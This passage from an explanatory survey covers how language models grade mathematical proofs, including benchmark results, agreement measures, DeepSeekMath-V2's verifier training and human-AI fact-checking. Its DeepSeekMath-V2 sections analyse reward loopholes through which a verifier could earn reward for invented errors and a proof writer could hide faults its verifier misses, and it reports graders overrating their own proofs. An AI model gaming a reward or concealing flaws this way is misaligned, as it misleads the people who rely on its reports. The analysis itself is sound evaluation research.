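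The wording of the task also mattered. When the researchers had models label every step and then took the first one marked wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Some weaker models did worse. The stronger models may have checked each step more closely when they had to label it.

Which model had written the solution also mattered. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in Gemini's work. Gemini was therefore worst at catching its own mistakes, at least partly because those mistakes were hard for any grader to catch.

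### Grading a whole proof

Mathematics competitions usually award a proof 0 to 7 points. A grader has to find the errors and decide how much they matter. A proof might lose one point for a missing explanation, or nearly all of its points for a false claim at the start.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested model graders on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs with expert grades. A grader sees only the problem and the proof, and must call the proof correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four categories are about equally common, so always giving the same answer would be right about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.3%. A version of Gemini that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO got 50.2%, so its skill at writing proofs didn't make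 it very good at grading them.

The same paper reports a much more impressive result for another grader, ProofAutoGrader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it graded 14 models' proofs, the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly.)

Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. ProofAutoGrader also receives a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem, and the correlation compares averages over 30 problems, which hides many individual mistakes. If experts give two proofs 7 and 0 and the grader gives them 0 and 7, both averages are 3.5. ProofAutoGrader may therefore be good enough to rank models but unreliable for any one proof. Luong and colleagues used human grades for their main results. They found that ProofAutoGrader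 sometimes missed major logical errors or was too harsh on correct but unusual solutions.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Correlation can also overstate agreement. A grader that gives every proof exactly one point too many still has a correlation of 1 with the expert. The share of exact matches can understate agreement, because a 6 in place of a 7 counts the same as a 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises disagreements by the square of their size and compares the result with chance:

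QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired grades) ÷ (average squared difference if the same grades were paired at random)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7:

| Grader | Grades | Exact matches | Average squared difference | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 6, 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 18.5 | 0.95 |
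| B | 0, 0, 7, 0 | 3 of 4 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 0.50 |

Grader A never matches the expert exactly but is always close. Grader B matches the expert three times, then gives a perfect proof zero. QWK is much higher for A. Someone who only wants to know which proofs are fully correct might well prefer B, because A never gives any proof full marks.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues used QWK to compare models with experts on a test called Trojan-Bench. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a particular number of points. The most common errors were logical gaps and theorems used where they don't apply. Two experts then graded each of the 48 resulting proofs. Their QWK with each other was 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each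 other 85% of the time.

No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme that listed the points for each part of the proof. Without the solution or the scheme, the best score was 0.53. The 0.70 threshold is a guideline from automated scoring in education, and would be low for deciding who wins a medal. The 20 models and settings tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.5, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and several smaller models.

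With the marking scheme, most of the models gave scores that were too high, GPT-5 by about one point on average and GPT-4o by about three. This may be because the researchers made the proofs by planting one error in a correct solution. Such a proof still closely resembles the reference, so a grader that mainly looks for the expected steps will find nearly all of them.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then judge which argument was fairest. Their procedure, MABGrader, devotes more of its attempts to the grades that look most promising. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts, it raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's QWK from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66.

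There were only 48 proofs of six problems, so a few unusual grades could change these scores noticeably. The gap between the best models and the experts is less certain than the large drop without a marking scheme.

### What a reference solution adds

The clearest evidence about reference solutions comes from Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had experts grade them from 0 to 7, and changed what the model graders could see. The table shows the percentage of grades within one point of the expert's:

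| What the grader saw besides the proof | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 49.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Reference solution | 65.3 | 57.0 | 30.3 |
| Marking scheme | 72.8 | 74.9 | 68.5 |
| Both | 76.5 | 73.2 | 66.4 |

A reference solution helped the stronger models because they no longer had to solve the problem before grading it, but the marking scheme helped more. Without this information, o3 scored poor proofs an average of 1.7 points higher than the experts did. It often detected that a proof was incomplete but had trouble judging how far the proof had got.

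Some of this improvement comes from the model grader using the same grading scheme as the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts, who judged about 85% of them reasonable, used them to guide their own grading. When o3 used a different machine-written scheme for the same problem, it agreed with the experts less. Two competent graders can disagree because they value parts of a proof differently, and a common scheme removes much of that disagreement. Although people gave the final grades, a model helped set the standard.

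Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both the reference solution and the marking scheme and takes the middle grade. Its grade was within one point of the experts' 77.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for two experts grading the same proof. The paper's claim that ProofGrader is "on par with experts" therefore doesn't refer to individual grades.

The claim is about best-of-N selection, in which o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and ProofGrader chose one per problem. The chosen proofs had an average expert grade of 4.14. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert grade would have given 4.62, while using a version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between 2.48 and 4.62, which is a very good result, but "close to experts" would describe it better. A grader can also select well without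 grading accurately, because one that gives every proof two points too many will still choose the same proof.

Ma and colleagues also found that graders can favour their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many on average, but graded o3's almost without bias. DeepSeek-R1 also overrated its own proofs, while o3 slightly underrated its own.

### Pass or fail at a hundredth of the price

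Many users only need to know whether a proof is good enough, not its grade out of 7, and a cheap grader may be enough for this. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel) tested this in August 2026 on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. It gave graders the reference solution, which the original test did not, and counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass.

About 70% of the proofs were fails, so a grader that failed everything would agree with the experts on 71.5% of them. Grayzel therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

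kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, given how often the model and the experts each passed proofs, so its kappa is (0.875 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.72. A grader that failed every proof would have a kappa of 0.

| Grader | Agreement on pass or fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
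|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |

The first four are too close to rank, and GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% came from the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. There is still fairly strong evidence that the two best cheap graders are about as good as the expensive ones, because the result held when Grayzel used the averages and accounted for several proofs answering the same problem. Naik and colleagues had found a gap between small and frontier models that did not appear here, and Grayzel suggests that the reference solution is the reason.

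When the three cheap graders vote on a proof, a stricter rule for passing it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Grayzel tested two rules on all 1,000 proofs. When two of three votes were enough for a pass, the graders passed 91% of the proofs that experts had passed, but about a quarter of the passes were wrong. Requiring all three votes cut the share of wrong passes to about one in seven, but also cut the share of good proofs that passed to 78%. The stricter rule makes sense if a person will rely on a pass without reading the proof.

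Some of the remaining disagreements are not clear mistakes by the graders. Of the 45 proofs that all three graders wrongly passed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5. The graders were told to answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round these proofs down to 1 or up to 6. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap graders on 18.

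### Why the same grader can look good or bad

Both 2026 studies included DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In Grayzel's study it was as good as models costing many times more, but in Ospanov and colleagues' it fell short of a standard meant for school assessments. Both results can be right, because the first compares it with other models and the second with a standard.

The grading scale explains part of the difference. If an expert gives a proof 3 and a model gives it 0, they agree that it fails, but QWK counts a three-point disagreement. The types of error also differ. Grayzel's proofs contain mistakes that models made, and some are so flawed that they are easy to fail. Trojan-Bench consists largely of correct solutions that someone has deliberately damaged in ways that are hard to see. It may underestimate how well graders do on ordinary model-written proofs, though its results are a reasonable warning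 about proofs that look convincing.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a reference solution in both studies, so access to one doesn't explain this difference. It does explain why results without one are so much worse, such as 54.0% on IMO-GradingBench and a QWK of 0.53 on Trojan-Bench.

All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current graders. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to hold for newer models, because the same models graded better with a marking scheme than without one in multiple studies, except for a few small models that couldn't follow the scheme.

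Competitions publish official solutions that people have already written and checked, and a grader can use these to judge competition proofs, but a new theorem has no official solution. Ospanov and colleagues say this makes their setup unsuitable for peer review, and Grayzel makes no claim about grading without a reference.

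## DeepSeekMath-V2: a grader whose own criticisms are graded

Mathematicians can often find the mistake in a proof without having seen a correct one, and a grader for new theorems has to do the same. In November 2025, DeepSeek, which had left step rewards out of R1, released a model trained to do this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a proof, reports its errors in words and gives it a score. DeepSeek used the scores as rewards to train a model that writes proofs. R1's answer checking wouldn't work here, because most proofs have no final answer to compare with a key.

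### Matching the experts' scores

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- **1:** the proof is complete and justifies every step.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
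- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof that relies on a result from a paper without proving it can't get a 1. The verifier learned these rules by reinforcement learning. It sees the problem and the proof, but no reference solution, and its reward depends on how close its score is to the expert's:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0 for a score of 1. It also gets no reward if it leaves out the written analysis or the score.

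This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), points out that at least one of these consecutive numbers is even, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6, without mentioning that one of them must also be divisible by 3. An expert might give this proof 0.5 for the missing detail. A verifier that gives 0.5 because "the factorisation is wrong" gets the full reward, although the factorisation is right. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether the verifier's reason is correct, the verifier can learn to earn high rewards while reporting hallucinated errors like those that people had to delete from CriticGPT's reviews.

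### Checking the criticisms

DeepSeek's solution was meta-verification, which means checking whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to match their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the errors are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them. Otherwise it gets 1. The team then multiplied the two rewards:

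verifier's reward = score reward × meta-verification score

For the divisibility proof, which the expert scored 0.5, this gives:

| Errors the verifier reports | Verifier's score | Score reward | Meta-verification score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3 is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

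The last row shows a limit of the method. The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. It only has to judge the reported errors, which is easier than searching a whole proof. Meta-verification therefore discourages false alarms but doesn't directly discourage missed errors, which only the score reward penalizes.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier's judgments were also part of the reward, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning which criticisms the meta-verifier accepts. The analyses probably did improve, but new expert grades would be better evidence.

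Graders often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs. When its reasons also had to match the experts' notes, the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across the models was 12.3 percentage points.

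Kong and colleagues also used meta-verification to train a grader, but their meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's full list of the errors in that proof, so it can penalise missed errors as well as invented ones. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but this approach takes a lot of expert work. The team used about 2,000 expert annotations and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that other models had checked.

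### Rewarding a proof writer for reporting its own faults

When DeepSeek asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore trained the proof writer to follow each proof with a self-analysis in the verifier's format. Its reward has two parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score

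self-analysis score = (1 − |writer's score − verifier's score|) × meta-verification score

The proof score comes from the verifier. Here are some possible results, assuming that any faults the writer reports are real:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
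| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof is flawed, reporting the flaws earns more reward than claiming the proof is correct. A correct proof earns much more than either, so the best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before finishing.

The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, though, which isn't always the same as accuracy. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1. A writer that reports the error and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that reports nothing earns 1.00. The writer can therefore learn to leave out exactly the faults the verifier misses.

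It isn't clear how much the self-analysis reward helps. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used most of DeepSeek's reward design to train a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model, but rewarded only the proof. Their system still reached a gold-medal score at IMO 2026. However, it combined three versions of a different model, one of which had learned from examples of self-assessment and meta-verification, so the score doesn't show how much the reward matters.

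### Labelling a proof automatically

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. At first, people labelled these with the verifier's help. It wrote several analyses of each proof, and people reviewed the errors it reported. But reviewing reported errors is exactly what the meta-verifier does, so the team automated that step too:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
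2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model runs m meta-verifications. The analysis stands if most of them confirm it.
3. A program finds the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least k analyses with that score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If none of the reported errors stand, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

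Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2, and the checks of one proof turn out like this (the results are invented):

| Analysis | Score | Meta-verifications that confirm it | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 each | None needed | – |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 0 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | 3 of 5 | Yes |

The lowest score is 0, and two analyses with that score stand, so the label is 0. A majority vote would have passed the proof, since five of the eight analyses found nothing wrong. If only two of the five meta-verifications had confirmed analysis 8, one analysis with a score of 0 would have stood, and the proof would have gone to an expert or been thrown out. The whole procedure takes 8 analyses and 15 meta-verifications.

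People wrote the scoring rules, scored the first proofs and graded the first analyses. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures.

The procedure guards against invented errors better than against missed ones. If the verifier overlooks the same error in all eight analyses, the meta-verifier has nothing to check and the flawed proof gets a score of 1. The next verifier then learns to approve proofs like it. Discarding disputed proofs is also likely to remove some of the hardest examples, as the Qwen team's agreement filter probably did.

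### Results from experts and from the verifier

The published results come from two kinds of grader:

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, easier half | 99.0% | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, harder half | 61.9% | Experts |
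| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024 | Proofs improved with more rounds of revision | DeepSeek's verifier |

The expert grades are strong evidence that the system can write correct proofs. The best human score on that year's Putnam was 90. DeepSeek arranged the expert grading itself, so these aren't official competition results.

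The verifier's figures deserve less weight. DeepSeekMath-V2 has an unfair advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the comparison because only it was trained on rewards from the same line of verifiers. The revision experiment shows that the verifier scored the revised proofs higher, but it includes no expert grades.

The competition results also took a lot of checking, all done by the same model that wrote the proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then chose eight analyses of each of the 64 best proofs, preferring those that reported errors, and revised the proof separately in response to each one. The process repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

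### Does passing 64 checks mean a proof is sound?

DeepSeek treats passing all 64 checks as grounds for high confidence in a proof. Every competition problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all the checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This is encouraging, but the model fully solved only 20 problems. Even if no wrong proof passed, 20 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% among proofs that pass.

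The argument for more confidence is that 64 checks are unlikely to all miss the same error. Suppose each check has only a 10% chance of catching it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 850. If each check has a 50% chance, the chance of missing it drops to 1 in 18 quintillion.

But the checks come from one model. Random sampling gives each analysis different wording and sometimes a different approach, but a model that wrongly believes a theorem applies in some situation may believe it every time. If 2% of flawed proofs contain an error that the model can never see, and it catches the rest 10% of the time, the miss rate after 64 checks is

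0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021

This is about 18 times the first estimate, and no number of extra checks will bring it below 2%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out a more general version in which some errors are harder to catch than others. The easy errors fail the early checks, so the flawed proofs that remain are mostly ones the grader has trouble with, and each further check helps less. In Han's example, half the proofs are wrong to begin with, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and correct proofs always pass. The table shows how many of the proofs that pass every check are still wrong, first for independent checks and then for checks with a correlation of 0.3:

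| Number of checks | Wrong, if checks are independent | Wrong, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With 64 checks, the correlated case gives about 0.1%, provided the grader has some chance of catching each error. These numbers come from a mathematical model, and nobody has measured the correlation for DeepSeek's verifier. They mainly show that the benefit of the first few checks is a poor predictor of how much the next fifty will add.

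Searching for a proof that passes makes a false pass more likely. One round of DeepSeek's revisions can produce 512 new proofs. If a problem is too hard for the model, all 512 may be wrong. If each wrong proof has an independent 0.12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues similarly found that very large searches turned up wrong solutions that their verifier scored highly. A pass after a long search on a hard problem is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

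Moshkov and colleagues found a real example. They ran 24 checks on each of 300 proofs from a development run, eight from each of three versions of Nemotron. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provided the reference grades. The system had accepted 25 of the proofs, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of these and 6 out of 7 to another. The remaining proof got 0. It wrongly assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid made no difference, and a counterexample disproves its answer. All 24 checks had given it full marks. If each check had independently had a 20% chance of catching the error, all 24 would have missed it less than once in 200 tries.

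The jury also overrated some proofs. At IMO 2026, official graders gave the Nemotron system 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Both the system's internal checks and the jury put the total at about 32, because they gave too much credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6. Models from different companies can therefore make the same mistake. The system received full marks on the four problems where a proof passed all the required checks, which is good evidence for a strict rule, though the sample is very small.

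### One reported error rejects the proof

Requiring every check to pass is called pessimistic verification. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely improved a grader, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as the number of checks grew. Perhaps only two checks in eight will catch a subtle error, which is enough to reject the solution under the pessimistic rule but not under majority voting.

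Averaging grades causes a similar problem. Experts had scored DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the harder half of IMO-ProofBench at 61.9%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used another DeepSeek model to grade each of these proofs 64 times. The average came to 73.8%, but the score fell to 57.7% when any proof with at least one grade of 0 was given 0. The researchers chose this rule after seeing that the average was too generous, so the result's closeness to the expert score isn't an independent test of the rule.

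Under a pessimistic rule, one invented error is enough to reject a good proof. A verifier that invents an error in 1% of its checks of sound proofs will reject 47% of those proofs if it checks each one 64 times independently. At 5%, it will reject 96%. Meta-verification is especially useful here because it trains the verifier to invent fewer errors. Telling a grader to be stricter can make it invent more. Naik and colleagues found that instructions designed to catch errors caused models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

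Moshkov and colleagues measured the tradeoff on their 300 proofs, using the two stricter versions of Nemotron:

| Checks that must give full marks | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The set contained many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates don't apply to proofs in general. Rejecting four out of five sound proofs does limited harm during a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better turns up, whereas accepting a flawed proof ends the search with a wrong result. The same rule would be much less suitable for deciding which proofs people should spend time on.

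Some apparent false alarms are mistakes by the experts. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that experts had marked correct but a pessimistic grader had rejected. In 20 such rejections by GPT-5, the model had found critical errors that the experts missed in nine and minor errors in another nine, while the other two rejections made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 made no sense. The reviewers were testing their own method, but the difference between the models is large. A single objection is usually worth taking seriously if a strong model raises it, but needs another check if the model is weak.

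### Checking smaller pieces

Repeating the same check 64 times is also wasteful. Huang and colleagues got better results from progressive verification, in which a model first checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter. It stops after any round in which it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and an obviously wrong proof needs only one.

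Compared with a single ordinary check, progressive checking raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught on IMO-GradingBench from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. The team also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro Preview revise its solutions to the IMO 2025 problems, then graded the results by hand. The model scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof per round, and 22 with progressive checking, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 checks. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only six problems.

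*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof by its logical structure instead of its length. A model rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checks each block, assuming that any other blocks it relies on are correct.

In one example, an earlier block proves that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later block treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. A reader could easily miss the change in the full proof, but it is much easier to see when the two statements are next to each other.

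Barkallah and colleagues ran the procedure eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. On Hard2Verify, this found about 90% of the wrong steps. Ordinary checking, also repeated eight times, found about as many but raised more false alarms. The block method had a clearer advantage on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors, finding significantly more of those errors. The rewriting step can introduce mistakes, so the model can also compare the blocks with the original proof and repair any differences before checking the blocks.

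## Google DeepMind's fact-checking study: when to ask a person and what to show them

When DeepSeek's automatic checks disagreed about a proof, the team could ask an expert. Asking helps only if the expert is more likely than the machine to be right about that particular proof. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), measured how often this holds for a simpler task. People and a model checked whether individual sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. The study directly tests which items a person should see and how much of the grader's work to show them, two decisions that come up whenever people and graders share the checking.

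The team was looking for complementarity, which means people and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. CriticGPT had not clearly achieved this, because raters liked its reviews about as much without a person's help as with it.

### A grader that votes on its own verdicts

The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

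The grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps, shown here for a statement that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C:

1. It splits the sentence into claims: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
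3. It selects quotations. One says that adults need 40 mg a day, and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
4. It explains what the quotations imply and gives each claim a verdict.
5. It gives the whole sentence a verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

The grader repeats all this 50 times for each sentence. A program discards attempts in the wrong format or with quotations that don't match the search results word for word, which leaves about 33 on average. The grader's final verdict is the most common one among these, and its confidence is the share of attempts that reached it. If 30 of 33 attempts end in "accurate", the confidence is 0.91. It can't fall below 0.5, because there are only two possible verdicts.

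A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the grader is right, so a grader with 0.9 confidence should be right about 90% of the time. The score in this study was fairly well calibrated. A score based on repeated attempts won't always be, because the attempts can agree on the same mistake, as Nemotron's 24 checks of a flawed proof did.

### Sending 280 sentences to people

In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without the grader's help. They could search the web but had no special training in fact-checking. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six of them was right 80.6%. The grader was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing it with people would have lowered accuracy.

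Jain and colleagues instead used routing, which sends some items to a machine and others to people. They accepted the grader's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the grader. Both were less accurate on these sentences than on the rest, but people's accuracy fell less.

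The published percentages give roughly these counts:

| Who judges the 280 sentences | Right on the 280 | Right on the other 1,638 | Total right | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 169 | 1,513 | 1,682 | 87.7% |
| People without help | 200 | 1,513 | 1,713 | 89.3% |
| People who see the grader's evidence | 237 | 1,513 | 1,750 | 91.2% |

(The paper gives 91.3% for the last row, and the difference is due to rounding.)

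Sending the 280 sentences to unassisted people therefore corrected a net 31 verdicts. At the first round's average pace of about 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence would take about 61 hours. That is about two hours for each additional correct verdict, and probably more, because these sentences are harder than average.

Routing by confidence also limits how many of the grader's mistakes people can correct. The grader made about 236 mistakes, but 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person saw them. Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences sent to them, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

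The team chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. But the exact threshold doesn't seem to matter much, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the grader alone.

### What to show the person

The grader's quotations and reasoning might help people even when its verdict is unreliable, or might mislead them. To find out, the team ran a second round with ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the grader's output, with a warning that it could be misleading.

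The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The team had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote.

| What people saw | All 280 | Grader's verdict right | Grader's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the grader | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
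| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the grader was right and much worse when it was wrong. The second effect is over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's wrong judgment and doing worse than without it. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average would have hidden the problem. People still over-relied when the confidence score was added, and also when they saw only the verdict and the confidence score. With the verdict alone, the drop when the grader was wrong was too small to be statistically significant.

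Showing people only search results and the quotations the grader had selected helped when the grader was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the grader drew the wrong conclusion from it, and people who don't see that conclusion have to draw their own. Search results alone made no clear difference, so the grader's choice of quotations seems to be what helped.

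The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The overall improvement from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that if quotations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time. But the team compared nine kinds of help with the same unassisted group, and a common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.006. The improvement from quotations misses that threshold, while the over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts easily meets it.

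The two opposed arguments, one for the sentence being accurate and one against, were a simple version of debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. People may have ignored the arguments because this group had at least twice as much text to read as any other. The grader also had no training in arguing for both sides, so the result is weak evidence against debate in general.

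The team also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. With the bonus, the accuracy of raters working without help rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the grader had got wrong. But raters who saw the grader's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, even with the bonus. Every kind of help also made people slower.

A separate experiment offers some support for showing evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. People rated the underlying documents as the most useful information in every condition, but they consulted them less when they also had a written explanation. The system always showed its verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding it helps. In early trials, participants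 only had to decide whether a claim was true, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task to make people pay attention to the system.

### Practised raters no longer needed the help

The 91.3% result comes from another round, in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, while the 71.3% for people without help came from the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may therefore be partly due to practice.

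They later ran a fairer comparison, with about 471 people in each group, all from the same, now more experienced, pool:

| What people saw | Individuals right on the 280 | Total accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the grader | 74.1% | 90.3% |
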